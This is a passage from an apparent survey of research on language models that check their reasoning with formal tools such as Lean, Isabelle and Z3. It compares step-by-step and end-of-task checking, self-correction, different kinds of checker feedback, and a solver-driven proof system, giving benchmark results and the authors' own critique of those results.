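| Benchmark | Chains that pass, before | Chains that pass, after | Right answers, before | Right answers, after |
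|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (short logical proofs) | 45.2% | 60.1% | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 33.4% | 81.4% | 82.0% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 25.2% | 80.0% | 81.4% |

More chains passed, but accuracy barely changed. Some revisions may have repaired bad arguments for answers that were already right, an improvement that accuracy doesn't measure. Others may only have made the wording easier to translate. On ProofWriter, the share of all chains that passed the check but gave a wrong answer rose from 2.7% to 6.0%, so part of the increase in the pass rate there came from chains with wrong answers.

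*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check solutions only after they are complete, and uses the results only to choose among them. A model writes five solutions to a mathematics problem. For each step of each solution, GPT-4o writes a Lean statement that would justify the step, and a prover model makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, no usable formalization, proved, or not proved. A small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score. Safe combines this score with one from a process reward model, a language model trained to rate steps by how likely they are to lead to the right answer, and selects the solution with the highest combined score.

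On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 49.1% right with one solution and 60.0% when Safe chose among five. Any reasonable way of choosing among five solutions would give part of that gain. The best reward model alone reached 58.1%, and the Lean-based score alone reached 55.1%. The Lean checks therefore added about 2 points to the best reward model's score, but they took roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a reward model needs. At least one of the five solutions was right for 70.8% of problems, so no method of choosing among them could have scored higher.

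### Checking during the reasoning

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check a model's reasoning as it works. The model is instructed to pause at each step that matters for the solution and call a checker. A formalizer model writes the step as a Lean statement, and the program confirms that Lean can read it. To catch bad translations, a model then turns the Lean statement back into English and compares it with the original step. If they match, a prover model tries to prove both the statement and its negation. The reasoning model receives the result and continues if the statement is proved, changes course if it is disproved, or proceeds with caution if neither proof succeeds. HERMES also stores proved steps and supplies the three most relevant ones as assumptions for the next check.

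The HERMES paper compares its method with a single pass and with an upgraded version of Safe that uses the same formalizer and prover. The comparison with Safe is between checking each step and using a check at the end as a filter. The table averages the published scores of three models (Qwen3-8B, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2).

| Benchmark | Single pass | Best of five, chosen by upgraded Safe | One solution with HERMES |
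|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.1% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| AIME 2025 (school competition) | 44.4% | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| CollegeMath | 74.7% | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| HARDMath2 (advanced applied mathematics) | 17.7% | 20.7% | 23.8% |

HERMES scored higher than the upgraded Safe in all twelve pairings of model and benchmark, by 3.4 points on average. Some of the margins are small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so HERMES's 3.4-point lead there with o3-mini amounts to one problem.

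HERMES also used less computation than the methods that sample five solutions. Its reasoning model generated about as much text as in a single pass, and a quarter to a sixth as much as in those methods. Total computation stayed close to that of a single pass even with the formalizer and prover included. The comparison therefore favoured the end check, which used more computation.

Giving the filter more solutions to choose from changed the result for only one of the two models tested this way. With Qwen3-8B, the upgraded Safe overtook HERMES once it had 20 or more solutions per problem, using roughly 28 times as many tokens. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it didn't overtake HERMES even with 60. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that sampling helps weaker models more because their solutions vary more in quality.

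Scores depended heavily on the quality of the checker, since a step check that mostly returns "neither" gives the model little to use. On HARDMath2, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 16.6% when the formalizer had one attempt at each step and 30.3% when it had four. On AIME, replacing the prover model with Lean's built-in automation cut the score from 66.7% to 50.0%, and removing the store of proved steps cut it to 60.0%.

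All of these scores count correct final answers, not valid proofs, so they measure the effect on logical errors only indirectly. HERMES and Safe also differ in more than timing. HERMES tries to disprove a step and tells the model the result, while Safe only records that a proof wasn't found and passes this to a scoring network. The advantage of HERMES could come from checking earlier, from telling the model the result, or from producing a more informative result.

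### Translating a proof sentence by sentence

Two further comparisons use existing proofs, which the model only has to translate into a proof assistant's language, so it can't choose a different argument after a rejection. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) compared translating a whole proof at once with translating one sentence at a time, where Isabelle checks each sentence before the model moves on to the next. The proofs came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems whose solutions average four to five steps. The translator was Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

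With one attempt each, 6.1% of proofs passed when checked sentence by sentence and 5.3% passed when checked whole. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the difference is about ten proofs, which could easily be due to chance. The sentence-by-sentence method was clearly faster, though. Among proofs that passed, it took 5.8 seconds to translate and 130 seconds to check, while the whole-proof method took 9.5 and 215 seconds.

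Retries helped much more. With up to ten attempts at each failed sentence, 27.9% of proofs passed. The rival method Don't Trust: Verify, which translates whole proofs, reached 25.3% with 64 attempts per problem. This fits the prediction that keeping accepted steps saves work, since ten attempts at every sentence produce at most about ten proofs' worth of text.

But 27.9% is far below what the simple theory predicts. If every sentence had the same chance of passing, the one-attempt result would put that chance at about 54%, and more than 99% of proofs would pass within ten attempts. Instead, half of the proofs still had no verified sentence after ten attempts. Many sentences were probably too hard for the translator, or for Isabelle with only its basic library loaded. How a proof is written also matters. When the researchers lightly rewrote 100 number theory proofs so that each step suited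 separate checking, the share that passed in full rose from 6% to 12%.

A later paper, *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite when it compared both methods on 184 undergraduate theorems in Lean. It also tested its own method, which first maps which steps depend on which, then turns each step into a separate lemma (a small theorem with its own statement and proof). All methods could retry up to five times using Lean's error messages. The table shows the share of complete proofs that passed Lean's checks when the methods used reasoning models.

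| Method | Proofs that pass | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, as lines of a single proof | 0.5% | 71,600 |
| Whole proof at once | 14.1% | 76,700 |
| Separate lemmas, each given all earlier ones | 35.3% | 98,500 |
| Separate lemmas, each given only what it depends on | 37.5% | 94,200 |

With the step-by-step method, one proof out of 184 passed Lean's check. Lean uses indentation to mark the structure of a proof, and the model couldn't keep the indentation consistent when it wrote a few lines at a time. Once a faulty line was left in the proof, nothing after it could pass. Separate lemmas avoid this problem because each has its own statement, and a placeholder can stand in for a missing proof. If one lemma fails, the others can still pass.

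Mapping the dependencies explains little of the difference in pass rates. When lemmas received every earlier result, 65 proofs passed, compared with 69 when lemmas received only the results they needed. Mapping improved faithfulness more, because a prover with every earlier result available can take a shortcut that skips part of the original argument.

The models differed too, with the lemma methods using models trained specifically to write Lean and the other two using a general commercial model. In a second run without reasoning models, the lemma methods again used different models from the other two, and the whole-proof method and the full dependency method tied at 2.7%. ProofFlow therefore shows that a step check can lose its advantage when one bad step spoils everything written after it, not that step-by-step checking is worse in general.

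### What would separate timing from the rest

Returning the checker's answer to the model helped in most of these experiments. It raised accuracy in answer-set programming and acceptance in the equivalence study by about 23 points each, and increased the number of chains that VeriCoT could verify. In the first two cases the model also made more attempts, so these gains alone don't show whether repairing an answer works better than generating a new one in the same running time.

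None of these studies isolates the effect of checking each step rather than checking at the end. That would require an experiment with the same model, checker and computing budget, varying only whether the model receives the verdict on each step before writing the next or receives all the verdicts after finishing. VeriCoT and the equivalence study locate errors at particular steps, but report them only after the model has written a complete draft. HERMES reports errors during the reasoning, but its closest competitor gives the model no feedback. Zhao and colleagues varied the timing in their arithmetic experiments, but they used a perfect checker and drew new samples after each failure.

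The short proofs in these benchmarks would also make the effect hard to detect. If each step has a 5% chance of error and checks are free and always correct, then by the formulas for expected writing, revising a finished eight-step proof from its first error takes only about 18% more writing than checking every step.

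## What kind of feedback lets a model correct its errors?

When a model revises its answers in a loop, the program can use a checker's verdict to stop as soon as an answer is right, and the model can use it to find out what to change in a wrong one. Both uses depend on accurate verdicts, so it matters who does the checking. The simplest method is intrinsic self-correction, in which a program prompts the model to review its own answer and write a new one, without a solver or formalization.

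### The model as its own checker

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models became less accurate when they reviewed and revised their own answers, though several other papers that year reported improvements. Four models answered a question, reviewed the answer for mistakes, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. All four ended with lower scores than they started with on both GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 fell only from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K, but from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA.

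Huang and colleagues traced the earlier gains to the answer key. Those experiments had used the key to stop the loop as soon as the model answered correctly, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%, but reasoning may have had little to do with that. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would fix half of its wrong answers in two rounds and reach 87.9%.

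A model can also judge single steps, which is closer to how a solver checks them. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected 4,640 short reasoning steps, half of them fallacious, covering 232 kinds of fallacy. Most models labelled 60% to 80% of the steps correctly, and GPT-4, the best, labelled 87.7%. If its errors were independent, GPT-4 would judge every step of a ten-step argument correctly only 27% of the time. Most models did worse on errors of logical form than on errors of content. In one fallacious step, the premises were that people with an outer ear can hear and that you have no outer ear, and the conclusion was that you can't hear. An SMT solver never misses this kind of error if the step is formalized correctly.

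### Graph colouring and planning

In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where answers are trivial to check. The model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. GPT-4 coloured 16 of 100 small networks correctly in one try. Each network had 10 to 17 points and about 24 links.

They then added a second GPT-4 prompt that checked each colouring and returned its criticism, for up to 15 rounds. The number of correct answers out of 100 fell from 16 to 1. The model wrote a correct colouring at some point in 40 cases, but the GPT-4 checker passed none of them. In 39 cases it reported clashes that didn't exist, and the loop went on to a worse answer. The other case counted as correct only because the colouring came in the last round. When a short program checked the links instead, the number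 of correct answers rose to nearly 40.

In a follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) added three more tasks of 100 problems each. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In Blocksworld, it plans moves that stack blocks in a given order. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same sort of problem with unrelated names for the actions and facts, such as "succumb".

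| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker that only accepts or rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% |

Self-criticism helped in Blocksworld, perhaps because GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans there, compared with 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. In the theory of redrawing, a false rejection only adds an extra attempt. In these experiments, the loop stopped after 15 rounds and returned its latest answer, so it lost any correct answer that GPT-4 had rejected along the way.

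### Self-checking in the models of 2025 and 2026

Models newer than GPT-4 check themselves better on some tasks. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measures the same trade-off as Dastidar's formula with two rates instead of four. Recovery is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and harm is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Revision leaves overall accuracy unchanged when the accuracy of the first answers equals recovery / (recovery + harm), and lowers it when the first answers are more accurate than that.

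Zhang's figures for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open reasoning model from Microsoft, show how much the starting accuracy matters. On Corr2Cause, a test of whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations, the model fixed 26.5% of its wrong answers and spoiled 3.4% of its right ones. On GSM8K it fixed 27% and spoiled 2.5%, which is slightly better on both counts. But it gained 7.3 points on Corr2Cause, where it started at 64%, and lost 0.3 points on GSM8K, where it started at 92.5%. With the GSM8K rates, revision breaks even at about 91.5%. (A length limit cut off about half of the model's first chains on GSM8K, so its rates might differ with more room to reason.)

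Across 29 open models, one round of revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Similarly, *MatSciBench* (2025), which tests models on materials science problems, reports that self-correction by five models without built-in reasoning improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In 70% of the worsened answers, the model had found a mistake that wasn't there. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, as expected from the formula.

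Self-revision does much better when the answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only takes substitution. One round of revision raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. It turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the problems, compared with up to 13.3% on two benchmarks of harder and less checkable questions. In 2023, GPT-4 failed at an equally mechanical check on graph colouring, so models have probably improved, though the tasks differ. Self-checking works best on problems like these, where the model needs it least because a solver can check the answers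 without errors.

Another reason a separate checking pass helps reasoning models little is that it mostly repeats work they have already done in the long chain of thought they write before answering. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models check solutions to problems from nine benchmarks. They measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the solutions a checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the solutions. When a model checked its own work, the gain was close to zero for the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found that Qwen3 models already checked themselves in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, while two older families did so in 1% to 2%. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-correction methods, likewise found that added methods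 gave reasoning models little improvement and took a lot of time.

A model also tends to miss the kinds of error it makes. Lu and colleagues found that checkers accepted more wrong solutions when the solutions resembled their own, and that a checker from a different model family helped more than the model itself. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B flagged 17.3% of its own flawed solutions and 44.1% of another model's. The two sets may differ in difficulty, since QwQ's own errors come from riddles it had already failed. Training can help. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained to judge their own solutions did so much more accurately, and recovered more often when continuing from reasoning that already contained an error.

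This research barely covers the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score when a separate call checked each answer. The model also worked on one link at a time, so the check may not be the reason for the score.

### Four ways to reject an answer

With a reliable external checker in place, the remaining choice is what to return to the model after a rejection. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, varied only this. Their system, VERIMED, works on safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, translated 64 requirements into a single set of constraints for Z3. (VERIMED also uses the solver to find requirements with more than one reading.)

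They wrote 65 questions that describe a state of the machine and ask what it must do. In one, blood is flowing at 90 mL per minute against a target of 200 and bypass mode is off, so the machine must sound an alarm. In another, the flow is the same but bypass mode is on, so the machine doesn't have to do anything. Of the 65 questions, 29 depend on one requirement, 15 depend on several, and 21 describe a state that requires no action.

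Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered by marking each relevant action true or false. VERIMED then used Z3 to test whether the answer followed from the requirements and the scenario. If it didn't, Z3 supplied a counterexample, a machine state consistent with both but not with the answer. The model had up to five more tries. Its prompt already contained the relevant requirements, so a message listing the violated ones added no new rules and only narrowed the search.

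| What the model received after a rejection | Right at first | Right in the end | Wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.2% | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| A generic rejection | 53.8% | 58.5% | 10.0% |
| The violated requirements | 46.2% | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% | 97.1% |

(The third row isn't quite consistent, because going from 46.2% to 80.0% means repairing 63% of the wrong answers.)

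The first prompt was the same in all four conditions, but the number of right first answers varied from 30 to 35, so the two-question difference between the first two rows is noise. The counterexample added 12 right answers in the third row, which is too many to be noise. Only one answer out of 65 remained wrong.

The counterexample looks stronger here than it might elsewhere because Hall and Eiers set the temperature, which controls how much the model's samples vary, to zero. A retry with no message therefore produced nearly the same answer again, so it is weak evidence of what fresh guesses could do. If the model had drawn six independent answers, each with a 46.2% chance of being right, at least one would have been right on 97.6% of questions. That is an upper bound, and the real figure would be lower if the model kept misreading the same requirements, but the experiment doesn't rule out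 that guessing without feedback would have done nearly as well as the counterexample.

The answers are also sets of true-or-false values. The message lists where the counterexample conflicts with the previous answer. Once the model knows which value is wrong, only one other value is left, so the message nearly gives the model the correction. Finally, the same checker wrote the messages and marked the answers, so 98.5% measures how often the model satisfied the formalized requirements. If a requirement was mistranslated, the feedback would have steered the model towards the wrong answer, and the score would have counted that answer as right.

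### Pointing to the step that failed

In other tasks the checker can't come so close to giving the answer, but it can point to where the reasoning broke down. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) used Isabelle to test explanations, each a few sentences meant to connect a premise to a hypothesis. In one example, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, the hypothesis is that people are outside, and the explanation is that a man and a woman are at the park.

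A model translates all of this into Isabelle's language, and automatic provers search for a proof. If they fail, the model writes a proof sketch and the provers try each step separately. In the example, the provers established that there is a man and a woman but failed on the claim that there are people outside, because nothing stated that men and women are people or that a park is outdoors. The model then gets the failed step back, revises the explanation and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

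Quan and colleagues then gave the model only a verdict of provable or unprovable, instead of the failed step. The table shows how many of the 100 explanations in each set the provers eventually accepted.

| Set of problems | GPT-4o, failed step returned | GPT-4o, verdict only | DeepSeek-V3, failed step returned | DeepSeek-V3, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 89% | 83% | 95% | 86% |
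| QASC (questions that combine facts) | 79% | 56% | 90% | 69% |
| WorldTree (multi-step science) | 56% | 17% | 73% | 41% |

The loss grows with the complexity of the problems, from 6 to 39 points for GPT-4o and from 9 to 32 for DeepSeek-V3. Explanations of everyday scenes have few places to go wrong, so the model can often find the gap unaided. Isabelle can't produce a useful message about the logic of a theory it can't read, and switching off the repair of syntax errors was the only other change that lowered scores as much. It reduced GPT-4o's score by 15, 21 and 32 points on the three sets.

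Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, go further and check the model's reasoning about why its answer should work. Their system, LORIS, looks for the loop invariants that a verifier needs to prove a property of a program. In their example, a variable a starts at 0, and a loop that runs m times adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it each time. A counter j starts at 1, and the loop ends when j exceeds m. The property to prove is that a ends up between −m and m.

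A model proposed the invariants that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and that j is at least 1. Both are true, but they don't prove the claim, because neither puts an upper limit on j. When Li and colleagues told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the useful invariant with the claim itself, which a verifier can't establish as an invariant.

LORIS instead has the model write out a proof of the condition that failed. A second prompt translates each step into an implication, which Z3 tests. In one example, a step inferred j = m + 1 from j > m. Z3 found that this doesn't follow, since j could be larger. LORIS returned the step to the model with the reason it failed. The model then added the missing invariant, j ≤ m + 1, and the verification succeeded.

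Li and colleagues ran LORIS five times on each of 460 C programs. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, it solved 445 programs at least once and succeeded in 93.1% of runs. Two rival systems that return counterexamples to the model, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, solved 414 and 409 programs and succeeded in about 85% of runs. LORIS generated four to seven times as much text per success, though all the systems had the same limits on time and tokens. The rivals also use different methods to assemble invariants from the model's partial answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Still, counterexamples seem to help less here than in VERIMED. Each one shows a single state that the invariants handle wrongly, and the model has to find a general rule that covers all similar states.

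No experiment compared LORIS with retries without feedback, but the published counts allow a rough comparison. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 700 of the 2,300 runs (30%) succeeded at the first attempt. Of the other 1,600, 1,352 (85%) succeeded after feedback, which took an average of 1.19 rounds on the programs solved. If each retry without feedback had a 30% chance of success, it would take five retries to solve about 85% of the failures, and the successful runs would need 2.3 retries on average. The real chance would be lower, since the failed runs include the harder programs. Feedback therefore probably did better than retrying without it. Part of the gain may come from the prompts, though, because the first instructs the model not to explain its answer and the later ones instruct it to analyse the problem first.

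The messages in LORIS are also sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues inspected 108 formalized steps by hand and found that 90 of them (83.3%) matched the model's prose. A bad message wastes a round but can't cause LORIS to accept a wrong answer, because Frama-C, a separate program verifier, checks the invariants themselves.

### When a bare rejection is enough

The graph-colouring and planning experiments gave very different results about feedback messages. Stechly and colleagues used the same sound checker to test three levels of detail: a message that only marked the answer as wrong, one that named the first error, and one that listed every error. They also tested the checker without any message, by sending GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer or the guesses ran out.

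| Task | Bare rejection | First error | All errors | 15 blind guesses | 25 blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

With 100 problems per task, differences of a few points mean little. In three of the four tasks, detailed messages did no better than bare rejections, and 25 blind guesses matched or beat both. Guessing also gave GPT-4 less text to read. In the loops with messages, each prompt contained all the earlier attempts, so the total text grew roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

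These results don't contradict VERIMED, because the messages narrowed the possible answers by different amounts. If an answer consists of five true-or-false values, there are 32 possible answers. A bare rejection rules out one of them, naming one wrong value rules out half, and listing all the wrong values leaves a single answer. In the Game of 24, four numbers can make up to 7,680 expressions. Telling the model that its last expression came to 12 rules out that expression and others with the same value, but doesn't indicate which of the rest comes to 24.

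The size of the answer space can't be the whole reason, because an open-ended explanation or invariant has far more possibilities than a Game of 24. Another difference is whether fixing one error creates another. In the colouring problems, each point has three or four links on average. If the model is told that points 1 and 7 clash, it can recolour point 7, but the new colour may clash with another neighbour. The model must satisfy all 24 links at once, and each message describes one or a few links that were already in the prompt.

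Corrections accumulate more easily in the other experiments. In Quan and colleagues' study, adding a sentence to fill a gap can't invalidate a proof step that already worked, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. The same holds for most of the work in LORIS. When the model adds j ≤ m + 1, the verifier can assume it while checking the other invariants, and the only new thing to prove is that j ≤ m + 1 holds throughout the loop. Detailed feedback is therefore more useful when there are more constraints, because a long argument has many places where a gap could be, whereas in graph colouring more constraints give a local fix more ways to fail.

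Blocksworld fits this account. A plan is a sequence of moves, so when a message names the first impossible move, the model can keep everything before it. GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems with that message and 60% when told only that its plan was wrong. But the same kind of message made no difference in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure with different names, so the model's strength on the task must matter as well as the structure. GPT-4 could evidently use the fact that a block was not clear to be moved, but not the equivalent fact about a move called "succumb".

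The results for LORIS also suggest that stronger models make better use of detail. Its lead over Clause2Inv in success rate was 8.2 points with GPT-4.1 and 7.5 with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but with the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini it trailed by 0.7 points. But a model that is right on 90% of its attempts at every problem would fix nine failures in ten by trying again, so feedback could add little. Detail should matter most for problems that the model keeps failing but could solve if it knew where it went wrong. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 140 programs that the model had failed on the first attempt in all five runs.

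Feedback on a single step can't correct some errors. LORIS with GPT-4.1 failed to solve one program with a branch that reverses the sign of a variable, y. The program can never enter that branch, so y never becomes negative. The model assumed that y could become negative, wrote invariants for negative values, and used each round of feedback to repair its reasoning about those values instead of dropping the assumption.

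## What changes when the solver keeps the state and the model only chooses steps?

LORIS failed on the program with the unreachable branch because the model was wrong about which values y could take. Language models often make this kind of mistake when they have to track a changing situation in their own text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that play the first moves of a board game against themselves. Pieces appear and vanish between moves, and the models give plausible reasons for moves that don't fit the position.

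An execution engine can keep track of the state and return it to the model after each step. The state describes where the work stands, such as which part of an expression is still to be processed or which goals are still open. This state feedback differs from the verdict feedback used in most of the earlier loops, where a checker judges something the model has written.

Zhou and Li tested state feedback directly in SCOPE, the system whose engine subtracts squares from an expression.

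### How SCOPE divides the work

SCOPE uses SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the specialized provers in the same study. It receives each problem as a list of integers, such as the coefficients of a polynomial, so there is no English to translate. It also writes no text. One of its two outputs gives a probability to each of 194 operators, and the other picks the operator's arguments from 352 possible values.

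At each step, the program takes the model's most probable operator and arguments, the engine executes them in exact integer and rational arithmetic, and the program adds the new state to the model's input. This repeats until the model picks an end marker. A compiler, an ordinary program with fixed templates, then turns the list of operators into a Lean proof, taking every number from the engine. Lean checks the proof, and a review program rejects it if it depends on an unproven assumption. On average, a problem takes about six choices and half a second.

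Some operators do a lot of mathematics. One test problem defines a function f by its increments and asks for a proof that f(n) = 4 − 12n + n² + 12n³ + 4n⁴. Two of the model's five steps use operators that solve a difference equation, that is, find a formula for a function from its increments. The model only has to recognize when to use them, and the engine finds both formulas.

### Five squares and a remainder

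Another test problem asks for a proof that, for all values of the variables,

v² + 2u² + 2w² + z² − 2yv + y² + 2x² + 4v − 12u − 4w − 4z − 4y − 8x + 57 ≥ −7

Adding 7 to both sides turns the constant into 64 and the right side into 0. The model then picks one square at a time, and the engine subtracts it.

| Step | Square removed | Written out | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−v + y − 2)² | v² + y² − 2yv + 4v − 4y + 4 | 2u² + 2w² + z² + 2x² − 12u − 4w − 4z − 8x + 60 |
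| 2 | 2(w − 1)² | 2w² − 4w + 2 | 2u² + z² + 2x² − 12u − 4z − 8x + 58 |
| 3 | 2(u − 3)² | 2u² − 12u + 18 | z² + 2x² − 4z − 8x + 40 |
| 4 | (z − 2)² | z² − 4z + 4 | 2x² − 8x + 36 |
| 5 | 2(x − 2)² | 2x² − 8x + 8 | 28 |

The original expression plus 7 is therefore a sum of five terms that can't be negative, plus 28, so it can't be negative either.

In the sixth and last step, the model classifies the remainder as zero, a square or something else. The engine's rule counts only 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49 as squares, so 28 is "something else". Any remainder that isn't negative completes the argument, whatever its class, but the compiler has a different closing template for each class. For 28, it writes one line for each of the five squares, a line stating that 0 ≤ 28, and a tactic that combines the six facts.

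### From 0 proofs to 191

Zhou and Li tested several versions of the system on 218 problems: 181 sums of squares, 24 "lemma towers" and 13 nested inductions.

| Who writes the proof text | State the model sees | Proofs Lean accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The model | one step old | 0 |
| The model, with the engine filling in the numbers | one step old | 1 |
| The compiler | one step old | 117 |
| The compiler | current | 191 |

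In the first version, the model picked a fully correct chain of operators for 117 problems but produced no valid proof for any of them. Its token accuracy, the usual measure, was 96.4% on 48 held-out proofs, but a proof in this domain contains many integers, and nearly all of them have to be correct. On 20 held-out problems, the model got about 79% of the integers right, and a proof had about 15 of them. If the errors were independent, about 3% of such proofs would pass, and one of the 20 did. On the 181 sum-of-squares problems in the test, the model got only 9% of the integers right.

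Wrong integers can't be the whole explanation, because only one proof passed in the second version, where the engine supplied the integers. When the compiler wrote the proofs for the same chains, 121 passed, so the words and symbols around the numbers must also have contained errors, which the templates remove. The compiler reproduced all 2,399 reference proofs in the main training set exactly, and Lean accepted its output for the reference chains of all 218 test problems. With the compiler, the score depends only on how often the model picks the right chain.

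### The last step

When the compiler wrote the text, the model still failed 101 problems. In each of them, its first mistake was at the last step, where it classifies the remainder.

This happened because the model's input held the state from before the previous step. In the worked proof, the model would have had to classify the remainder from 2x² − 8x + 36, repeating the engine's calculation of 36 − 8 to get 28.

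Zhou and Li tried two remedies. The first put the current state in the input. The second weighted mistakes on the last step five times as heavily in training, because every failure happened there. They trained one model with each remedy, one with both, and one with neither, using the same data in the same order.

| | Normal weight on the last step | Five times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| State one step old | 117 | 110 |
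| Current state | 191 | 172 |

With the current state, the model solved 74 more problems. The extra weight reduced the number solved in both rows. It pushes the model harder towards the right class but doesn't give it the number that determines the class. Without that number, the model can probably still reduce its training error by learning accidental patterns in the training problems, which lead to confident mistakes on new ones. Consistent with this, the number of wrong last steps to which the model gave a probability of 90% or more rose from 55 to 69 with the extra weight, and fell to 12 with the current state and normal weight.

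This doesn't explain why the extra weight also led the model to solve 19 fewer problems when the right number was in the input. The weight may have disturbed the rest of the training, or the drop may be partly chance, because Zhou and Li trained each version only once. Five other models, with different output layers, sizes or training data, scored between 170 and 184, so differences of 10 or 20 problems are hard to interpret. The gain of 74 is much too large to be chance.

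However, the gain comes from a very easy decision. Once the model sees 28, it only has to know whether 28 is one of six numbers. It always recognized a remainder of zero, and all 27 remaining failures were confusions between "square" and "something else". A single line of code could make this choice without error, which would raise the score to 218 because the model got every earlier step right. Zhou and Li left the decision to the model so that the score would measure its choices from start to finish. Their experiment therefore measured how much a small model gains from reading a number instead of calculating it.

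### Damaging proofs on purpose

Zhou and Li tested the product law without a model by damaging correct proofs, using the 2,399 reference proofs from the training set and the 218 from the test set. In each trial they kept each integer with probability p and otherwise replaced it with a random number of similar size, with p ranging from 0.99 down to 0.50. If every integer matters, a proof with k integers should pass with probability pᵏ. Over 3,570 trials, this formula predicted that 53.0% of the proofs would pass, and 55.8% did.

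The difference comes from integers that don't have to be right. Lean rejected all 432 damaged coefficients and exponents, and all the damage in the induction and lemma-tower proofs. The damage it accepted was all in sum-of-squares proofs, either in the multiplier in front of a square or in the constant inside it.

A proof can still pass when a multiplier is changed. The second line of the worked proof states 0 ≤ 2(w − 1)². If the 2 becomes a 3, the line is still true, and the closing tactic can multiply it by ⅔ to recover the fact it needs. In a separate count, all 25 proofs with one damaged multiplier passed. Changing a constant inside a square gives a different fact, and the proof probably still passes only when the remainder leaves some slack. The exponent in the product law should therefore be the number of integers the proof depends on.

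The damage was random and independent by design, much like the simulated trials behind the 4/δ bound. The experiment therefore shows that almost any wrong integer breaks the proofs, but it doesn't test whether a model's errors are independent. The only evidence for independence comes from the 20 held-out problems, where the predicted number of successes was less than one and the actual number was one.

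### How far the result reaches

The same generators produced the training and test problems, but no problem appears in both sets. The model solved all 37 induction and lemma-tower problems with both the old state and the current one, so the increase from 117 to 191 solved problems came entirely from the 181 sums of squares, where the model went from 80 to 154.

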